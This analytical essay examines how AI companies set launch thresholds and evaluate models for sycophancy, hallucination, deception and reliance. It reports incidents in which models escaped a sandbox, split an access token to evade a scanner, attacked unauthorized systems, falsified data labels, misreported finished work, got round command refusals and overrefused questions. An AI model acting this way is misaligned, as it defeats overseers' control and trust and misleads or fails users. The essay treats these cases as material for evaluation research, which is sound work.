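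A hard limit treats 1.9 and 2.1 points of harm as different in kind. In the table, the company rejects an update with a ten-point gain because its flattery is a tenth of a point over the limit, yet it can launch one that gains only half a point and is nearly as flattering. Rejecting the first makes sense only if λ is at least 4.8, and launching the second only if λ is at most 0.26. Given time, engineers could probably reduce 2.1 to 2.0 without giving up much. But a test of ordinary size can't distinguish these values, so chance will often decide which updates the company holds back.

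Threshold deontology in moral philosophy has a similar problem. Its defenders hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they do more good than harm, but become permissible when enough lives are at stake. Nozick left open whether his side constraints give way in a catastrophe. Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any threshold looks arbitrary, and that one additional life shouldn't completely change what morality requires.

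Arbitrariness is a less serious objection to a company's launch limit than to a moral theory. A moral theory is supposed to be true, whereas a launch limit only has to work better than the alternatives. A speed limit of 50 is also arbitrary, but drivers and the police still benefit from knowing what it is.

Holding back an update also keeps the old version's faults in use. Suppose a candidate reduces the share of factual answers with an error from 6% to 4% but exceeds the flattery limit by half a point. If the chatbot answers 100 million factual questions a week, each week of delay means two million more wrong answers. The company built the old version too and chooses to keep running it, so the argument that adding a harm is worse than failing to remove one, which a believer in side constraints might make, seems weak here.

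Two blocking behaviors can also conflict. A coding agent may find that it can't finish a repair without changing a file it has no permission to touch. Engineers can train it to stop and ask, but it may then also stop at obstacles it was free to work around. Suppose the company allows an agent to exceed its permissions in at most 1% of tasks and to give up needlessly in at most 10%. Its engineers produce three versions:

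| Exceeds permissions | Gives up needlessly |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 1.3% | 11% |
| 0.8% | 14% |

None of the three meets both limits. A weighted rule would at least rank them. If both limits were set relative to the current model, the company could keep running that model, but under fixed limits the current model might fail too.

A company can decide beforehand which behavior takes priority. For an agent with access to other people's systems, staying within permissions should probably come first, because a user can restart an abandoned task but may not be able to undo an unauthorized change. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model partly because it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

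### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented hard limit in the AI industry lasted about 29 months. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

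When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the old rule with pushing it to build better classifiers, which block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company put the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, into use in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost.

Anthropic had also loosened the policy several times before dropping the pledge. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped specifying its capability tests in advance and doubled the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders because it judged that the relevant threats mostly didn't involve employees stealing the model. Each change may have been sensible,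 but a limit doesn't constrain a company much if the company can rewrite it just before reaching it.

Anthropic gave three reasons for removing the pledge. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it also couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. A report by the research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

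These reasons all involve competition. Anthropic now argues in its policy that if it paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company cited "heightened competition" more directly in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that he was mainly correcting design flaws. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the security requirements by then without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were nearly good enough, though he doesn't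 think Anthropic gave in to it.

This is a serious objection to hard limits of any kind. A limit is supposed to keep commercial pressure out of the launch decision, but the pressure can shift to how behavior is measured. A team that can't argue about how much weight to give flattery may start arguing about whether an answer counts as flattering. Karnofsky also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

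Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of such promises and had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that a Wall Street Journal account blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

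Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Apart from this promise, it now relies mostly on public risk reports and on goals that it grades itself against but can revise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of these goals, to have an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

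In November 2026 Anthropic paused although no rule required it to. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic might extend the delay in January and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence that pausing is cheap, and chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

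The pause shows that a company can hold back a model without a hard limit, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting the next decision. Amodei (2026) promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI, wanting to protect their intellectual property, have already fallen short of a September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

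Hard limits can sometimes survive competition. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements, which took a lot of work but were achievable, but it abandoned a pledge to pause that might have stopped its development for years. Karnofsky similarly concludes that a target works best when it is "ambitious but achievable". A limit on flattery should be easier to keep than the pledge to pause, because blocking an update over flattery usually takes only a few weeks of retraining. However, Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests could easily be worse for flattery, because graders may disagree about what counts as flattery.

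### Waivers, budgets and outer limits

A company can keep a hard limit but allow a named person to waive it in writing. Anthropic's current policy has a version of this. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also use the report to compare competitors' models and safeguards and describe what it did to warn the public.

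For the update with a gain of 3 and a harm of 4, an executive would have to sign a statement explaining why the company should exceed its two-point limit. Granting this waiver implies a λ below 0.75, while refusing one for a gain of 3 and a harm of 5 implies a λ of at least 0.6. A series of such decisions would reveal the weight the company actually uses, and the board could see if it kept falling.

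Waivers can become routine, and if executives grant nine out of ten requests, the limit will rarely block a launch. Publishing the waivers would help. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues wanted to change Anthropic's safeguards, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk without ruling out reasonable ones.

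An error budget limits the total harm over a period instead of the harm from each update. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a Google service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. When failures exceed the budget, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do next, the chief technology officer decides.

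Google's *Embracing Risk* justifies the error budget by arguing that, beyond a certain point, extra reliability slows down new features and most users don't notice the difference. Google doesn't always block releases when a service exceeds its error budget. In a worked example from Google Cloud, one outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget and background errors use up the rest, but releases can continue if engineers judge that kind of fault to be rare enough or adequately fixed.

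Suppose a chatbot company grades 100,000 randomly chosen conversations every four weeks and allows up to 9,000 of them to be flattering. The current version flatters in 8%, which leaves room for 1,000 more. An update that adds four points would use up that room in one week if everyone received it, but would use only 200 in four weeks if 5% of users did. This budget therefore gives the company a reason to roll out updates carefully, and it also catches slow drift that a limit on each update can miss.

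Freezing releases when the budget runs out works less well for a model than for a website. A website's engineers have usually fixed the outage by then, so the freeze gives the service time to recover. A flattering model goes on flattering people until the company replaces it, and a freeze would keep it in service, so the company would also have to roll back the update. Because the company would act only after users had received the bad answers, a budget suits occasional factual errors better than dangerous advice.

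A third option is to set a hard outer limit and weigh gains against harms inside it. The FDA does something similar when it is stricter about losing a drug's whole benefit than about losing slightly more than planned. With an outer limit of five points and λ = 0.5, the company would still launch the update that adds four points of flattery, although it is close to the limit. To avoid this, the company can demand more gain for each point of harm as the harm approaches the limit:

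G > λH / (1 − H/5)

An update with one point of harm then needs a gain of more than about 0.6, one with two points needs 1.7, and one with four points needs 10. The company would hold the update with a gain of 3 and a harm of 4. It would launch the one with a gain of 10 and a harm of 2.1, and hold the one with a gain of 0.5 and a harm of 1.9. These last two decisions reverse the strange results from the two-point limit. Mathematicians use similar formulas, called barrier functions, to keep a calculation from crossing a boundary.

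The formula would be hard to explain to the public, and a team could still argue about λ. But the company could publish the outer limit alone, and outsiders could check whether updates stayed within it. The company would also have to rule out waivers of this limit, because executives would be most tempted to grant one when a very harmful update was also very popular.

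## Tests for sycophancy, hallucination, deception and personality

A company must be able to measure flattery before it can limit it or weigh it against other goals. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. By late 2026 it had published results on sycophancy, factual errors, emotional reliance and false reports by agents, and academics had built tests that anyone can run. In most of these tests, a model answers a set of prompts, a second model grades the answers, and the score is the share of answers that fail.

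### Sycophancy

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Its offline test used messages that resembled real traffic and might lead a model to give a bad answer. The newest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. gpt-5-main, which OpenAI named as its successor, scored 0.052, or 64% lower.

OpenAI also looked for sycophancy in real conversations from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results agree well with the offline ones, so the offline prompts probably capture much of the flattery that users receive. But the two models differed a lot, and the offline test might miss a two-point rise between similar versions.

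SycEval, an academic test, measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) ran it with 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. A model that first answered correctly then faced four increasingly forceful rebuttals written by another model. For example, a model might correctly answer that 48 bread rolls fill eight boxes of six. The user first simply disagrees, then claims to be a mathematics teacher, then offers a plausible but faulty argument, and finally cites a source.

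SycEval's score is the rate at which a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one. It was 42.6% for SmolLM3, 45.7% for Tülu 3 and 67.9% for OLMo 3. These are small open models, so the figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, so a company that uses SycEval as a launch gate should also check that the model gives up wrong answers when the user is right.

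ELEPHANT measures flattery on prompts where there is no correct answer for the model to abandon. It includes 3,027 requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on a questionable assumption, and 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided they had. A model judge checks whether the answer validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts an assumption it should challenge. Helping the man with the knitted phone covers write his resignation letter without questioning his plan would be sycophantic by the last of these standards.

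The three models' averages over four of these measures ranged from 74.0% to 86.8%. Zero would be a bad target because sympathy for someone whose dog has died also counts as validation. A company could instead aim for the rate in ELEPHANT's human-written answers, which the same judge scores.

One part of the test uses 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides. A model that tells both people they were in the right has flattered at least one of them, and testers can see this without deciding who was right.

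Yang and colleagues also tested the models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. A company should therefore run its sycophancy tests after any change to the training data, even if it hasn't changed the reward signals. The GPT-4o update suggests that reward signals can still make a model much more sycophantic.

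Single-message tests can miss a model that gives in when the user later questions its answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and 15.5% to 34% when the user said the answers were wrong.

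Most of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but it isn't clear how much accuracy the models lost. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should reduce accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points. The models also predate GPT-5, so the experiment is better evidence that tests should include longer conversations than it is for any particular rate.

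### Hallucination

To estimate how often users receive false statements, a company has to test its model on ordinary prompts. It needs many of them, because the model answers most correctly. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, the company needs about 5,100 prompts per version to detect the rise reliably. On harder prompts, where the same update might raise the error rate from 20% to 30%, it needs about 390 per version.

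OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on a hard set of this kind, made from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that gave it little time to reason.

Choosing prompts in this way can favor the new model. If an old model gets a question wrong one time in five, and a user flags the mistake, it will probably get the question right on a second try. A fair comparison therefore requires running both models again, as OpenAI appears to have done. Even then, the set consists of earlier models' persistent mistakes, so it misses mistakes that only the new model makes.

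Users also flag only the errors they notice. The woman who asked when her town's bridge opened would not have flagged the wrong year, because she didn't know the right one. Tests based on complaints may therefore underrepresent the false statements that people are most likely to believe.

A model can also reduce its errors by refusing to answer. In OpenAI's (2025) hallucination tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. None of the models could browse the web, so refusing was often reasonable.

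Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. Both are wrong on a third of the questions they answer, but the second gives three times as many false answers and three times as many correct ones. A limit on false answers alone would favor the first model, so a company also needs a limit on needless refusals.

### Deception

OpenAI's simplest test for deception gives a model a task that requires a web search and a search tool that doesn't work. OpenAI counts how often the final answer fails to mention that the search failed. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%.

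This test leaves graders little to interpret, so it is a good candidate for a hard limit. But it covers only one kind of dishonesty. A model could pass by admitting that it couldn't search and then inventing the facts.

A broader test counts how often coding agents falsely claim in their final reports that they finished an action, had access to a tool, checked their work or were still working in the background. OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce such claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol made them about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI also left out the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage these claims, so users should see fewer of them than in the test.

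OpenAI's "Blocker Deception" test is presumably meant to catch agents that leave obstacles out of their reports. These omissions may be harder to detect than false statements because every sentence in the report can be true.

Small changes to a test can affect scores as much as changes to a model. In another of OpenAI's tests, a second model refuses to let an agent run a command, and OpenAI counts how often the agent tries to get around the refusal. When OpenAI first published the Astra card, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases. On September 22, after slightly updating the test, OpenAI reported 7.3% for the same model. The updated test probably explains most of the difference, although OpenAI notes that its comparison scores sometimes come from later versions of a model.

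GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed a fixed limit of 6% on the first test and failed it on the second, which is another reason to rerun the old model whenever a test changes.

Outside evaluators look for more deliberate deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehavior, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence of honesty, because it had only three days and found that Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

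### Personality and emotional reliance

OpenAI has better tests for emotional reliance than for personality in general. In the test set it introduced in October 2025, OpenAI used model judges to check whether each answer broke its policy. This can catch a chatbot that urges a lonely user to rely on it instead of friends, but a cold answer still passes if it breaks no rule.

In the newer tests, one model plays a user who is in distress or becoming attached to the chatbot, and adapts to the candidate model's replies. This can reveal problems that develop only over a long conversation. OpenAI measures the share of the candidate's messages that comply with its policy, and reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

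A model can score high on this measure and still produce violations in many conversations. If each reply has an independent 95% chance of complying, 40% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that percentage but also make the score less precise. Sharing a scenario among several prompts reduces precision in the same way.

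Each version's score on Luna's mental health test in October had a standard error of about one point. With errors that large, a company can't reliably distinguish a two-point fall from chance. OpenAI would need a test about five times as large to pass a harmless update 90% of the time under a two-point non-inferiority margin, which requires evidence that the new version is less than two points worse.

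Length is one part of a chatbot's manner that a company can measure exactly, but it can also distort other scores. In HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, graders check each answer against a list of points it should cover. Longer answers have more chances to cover them, so OpenAI adjusts the score:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters per answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, and adjusting for length raised its score from 55.6 to 57.0. GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged only 977 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 47.1 to 53.2, still 3.8 points below its predecessor's adjusted score.

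OpenAI said that such short answers fell outside the range it had used to set the adjustment. The lower score could mean worse health advice, or only that the adjustment gave too little credit for brevity. On a version of HealthBench for health professionals, GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than its predecessor. OpenAI released the model, but a blocking rule on the general version of HealthBench would have required it to find out first whether the health advice had become worse.

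These tests might not catch the chatbot that answers news of a dog's death with a numbered list of cremation options. The list doesn't break any mental health policy, and ELEPHANT would probably score it as less sycophantic than two sentences of sympathy. To block this regression, the company would need people to compare replies from the old and new versions, or at least a written standard for warmth that a model judge could apply.

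### Tests built from real incidents

Companies usually write tests for faults they expect, but they can also write tests based on faults that surprised them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. An employee told it to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub.

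In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two so that the scanner wouldn't recognize it, and said openly that it was doing this. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught either behavior.

OpenAI stopped employees from using the model and turned the failures into tests. It then trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the remaining cases minor. It restored limited access after these checks, so they served as a gate, but it published no scores or pass mark. It reported that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

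After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built another test from very hard hacking exercises in which a model has to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI placed a second copy of the text in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the actual exercise in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement gave a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably for different settings.

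OpenAI said it hadn't trained Astra on imitations of the incident, which makes the result more convincing, but the test covered only two kinds of planted system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade using it.

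Astra sometimes identified AISI's exercises as possible simulations, so its rate in real situations could be lower than the one AISI measured. A company that treated zero attacks in OpenAI's test as proof of safety would still have missed a closely related fault, because a test based on one incident is best at preventing a repeat of that incident.

How much a score of zero reveals also depends on the size of the test. In September 2026, OpenAI tested dots, an always-on agent that runs on Astra, with misleading notifications that encouraged it to do things the user hadn't authorized. OpenAI found no misbehavior in 151 tasks. If dots actually misbehaved in 2% of such tasks, a test of that size would still find no misbehavior about 5% of the time.

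### Replaying conversations to forecast behavior

Tests on unusually difficult cases can't show how often a fault will occur after release. OpenAI now also estimates this by replaying past conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how it works:

1. OpenAI takes a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying details.
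2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the candidate writes the next reply.
3. A model judge looks for faults in the replies. If it finds 30 false claims about using a tool in 200,000 replies, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.
4. After the release, OpenAI has the same judge grade real replies and compares the rates.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) checked forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behavior in GPT-5.4 and made forecasts after the fact for three earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

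The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. A company with a limit of 5 per 100,000 would have approved a model that exceeded the limit sevenfold. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

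The forecasts were much better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, which cover forbidden content such as sexual material. Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the tests on difficult prompts did so in 7.

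This result is awkward because OpenAI says it uses the difficult prompts for "system cards and launch decisions". Seven out of 13 is about what chance would produce. The sample is small, and a test that was right three-quarters of the time would do this badly about 8% of the time. But a company that blocks launches based on such tests should want better evidence that they predict what users will experience.

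The replay method did less well when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Its predictions were more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviors but no better on average. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its predictions were more accurate for 8. A launch gate needs to catch these larger changes, but a company can't know in advance which behaviors will change that much.

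Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, so they could not adjust them to fit. However, the forecasts included an improvement to the method that they made after the model's release, so the result is a little weaker than a forecast made before launch.

Replay also can't reliably measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. For a service with 900 million weekly users, a fault at that rate would occur 4,500 times a week if each user sent only one message. And because the candidate writes only one reply, replay could miss flattery that builds up over several exchanges with the user. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts for the behaviors OpenAI tracked.

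To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with another model imitating the tools. A monitor looked for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%.

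Although Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Astra would have passed a limit on total flags, but a separate limit on credential searches might have blocked it.

OpenAI presented the Astra result as a signal about internal use, not as a measure of the model's safety for the public. The best evidence for such forecasts therefore still comes from the GPT-5 series, where they were useful for predicting the direction of change but sometimes badly wrong about rates.

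Outsiders can use the same method without OpenAI's private data. OpenAI tried it on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its own models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. With public data, the method is too imprecise to enforce a two-point margin, but outside researchers could use it to spot a large change.

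The published forecasts cover forbidden content and misconduct such as lying about tools, but OpenAI says the method could measure any behavior. Flattery seems a good candidate because it is common.

### Tests by other developers

A company tends to test for the problems it already has in mind, and another developer may think of different ones. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritized, including spirituality, whistleblowing and bizarre behavior. OpenAI also said that Anthropic had found room for improvement in OpenAI's models, mostly in areas OpenAI was already working on, such as cooperation with people who want to misuse a model.

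It is hard to rank the models from these results. Testers had developed some of OpenAI's prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the prompts might have missed different weaknesses in Claude. In one test of resistance to misuse, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI corrected for mistakes by its automatic grader. The models were already in use, so the exchange could not have blocked their release. To do that, it would have to happen before launch, when companies are much more reluctant to give a competitor access.

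Anthropic also uses automated audits, in which one model plays the user and another scores the conversation for problems such as sycophancy and deception. The model playing the user can follow up on a suspicious answer, so it can find faults that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But the conversations differ each time, so a company needs many of them to tell a real regression from a difference in questioning. AISI used a version of Petri, Anthropic's tool for such audits, to test Astra.

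### Which tests can stop a launch

The owners of these tests are clearer about how they score a model than about what happens if it fails.

| Test | Stated role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment evaluation before internal use | Blocking |
| OpenAI's difficult prompts on forbidden content | Used in launch decisions |
| OpenAI's sycophancy test | Part of the release process, under the May 2025 commitment |
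| OpenAI's emotional reliance and mental health tests | Part of baseline safety testing, under the October 2025 announcement |
| Factual errors flagged by users | Reported as a comparison with the previous model |
| Broken search tool and coding reports | Reported as a comparison with the previous model |
| Replay of past conversations | Informs launch decisions alongside other tests |
| The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported after the models' release |
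| SycEval and ELEPHANT | Academic research, with no role in a company's launch decisions |

The broken search and coding tests appear under "Alignment" in the Astra card, so they may be part of the blocking evaluation. But OpenAI presents the results only as improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol and gives no pass mark.

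## Setting thresholds for behaviors that are hard to measure

Flattery has no natural pass mark, and a company that picks one may find that its score partly measures something else.

### When the score misses the behavior

Many safety tests record only whether a model refused a bad request. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) examined how well such a yes-or-no result measures flattery in Google's Gemini models. Keough gave 350 prompts in seven categories to eight models from three generations. Each model answered under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a short instruction to challenge false claims, and with a longer reasoning procedure. This produced 8,830 responses, including some reruns.

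A Gemini model graded every response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and, separately, for how far it complied with the request. A response passed if the tested model refused or offered an alternative.

Without special instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in generation 3.0. When users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities, the share of responses that passed fell from 72% in generation 2.0 to 43% in generation 2.5. Even a crude pass-or-fail test would have caught that regression.

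The verdict worked much less well in other cases. When users asked for approval of a lifestyle choice, about 97% of responses passed, although this was the second most sycophantic category. In another case, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow", and the model called it a breakthrough and the user a visionary. The judge gave this answer the worst possible score for sycophancy, but it passed because the user had asked for nothing harmful.

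Overall, the verdict explained 29% of the variance in the judge's own sycophancy scores across responses. No use of the refusal score could have explained more than 35%. When three other model judges regraded 1,200 of the responses, that limit ranged from 42% to 56%. A company therefore can't fix such a test by making the pass mark stricter, and has to grade sycophancy directly.

The audit has several weaknesses. The main judge was also one of the eight models audited, and the five human raters included Keough himself and three of his relatives. These raters treated refusing and not flattering as nearly the same thing, so the gap may partly reflect how model judges apply the grading instructions. Responses to the same prompt also resembled each other, which made the 8,830 responses about as informative as 1,700 independent ones. The regression in generation 2.5 still appeared in a comparison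 that accounted for this similarity, so it is better supported than the exact percentages.

The raters agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for the first question and 0.21 for the second. A limit of 2.2 on the average score is hard to defend if raters can't agree whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4.

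The short instruction reduced average sycophancy across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16. A company should therefore test a candidate with the instructions it will have in the product, so that the limit applies to the model as people will use it.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that grades flattery directly will still make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of flattering answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. If the true rate of flattery is p, the judge will report

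reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and an update raises the true rate from 10% to 13%. The measured rate would be 0.85 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13% for the old version and 0.85 × 13% + 0.05 × 87% = 15.4% for the new one.

Both measured rates are too high, but the measured rise is too small, at 2.4 points instead of 3. A fixed limit of 15% would block the update even though its true rate is 13%. A two-point limit on the rise would be too lenient, because a true rise of 2.4 points would be measured as less than two points and pass.

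Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version this gives (0.154 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.13, the correct rate.

Some judges are about this accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 when judging whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. But Keough's judge missed three of the nine responses that his raters considered sycophantic. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. A company learns very little about how many defects there are when such a judge reports almost none.

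People have to label a sample of answers to estimate a judge's error rates. If they labeled 100 flattering and 100 acceptable answers, the corrected rate of 13% would be uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction, no matter how many prompts the judge graded.

Comparing two versions takes fewer labels. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, the true rise is the reported rise divided by 0.80. The same 200 labels would then put the true rise between about 2.7 and 3.3 points, ignoring the test's sampling error. The correction magnifies that sampling error, so under the earlier non-inferiority formula, a two-point margin would require about 9,300 prompts per version instead of 4,730.

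The judge's error rates may differ between the two versions. Suppose the new version flatters more subtly, and the judge's sensitivity to it is only 0.65. The measured rate is then 12.8%, so a true rise of three points looks like a slight fall.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal when model judges graded two small models' answers to biology questions. He measures a judge's quality with J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Guessing gives a J of 0, and a perfect judge has a J of 1. One judge's J was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one first with high confidence. The judges did better in mathematics, but one judge's raw scores still put one model 4.6 points behind the other when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

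A company should therefore have people label some of each new candidate's answers and check whether J has changed. If it reuses old labels, the correction will be least reliable when an update changes how the model flatters.

### Disagreement about which model is worse

Labels don't help if people disagree about what the company should be trying to reduce. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and stopped letting users choose between models. GPT-5 scored so much better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's sycophancy test that it would have met almost any threshold.

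Many users considered GPT-5 a regression from GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, they called it "sterile" and complained that it answered "briefly and dryly". Within days, Altman said ChatGPT Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". The company also set out to make GPT-5 warmer.

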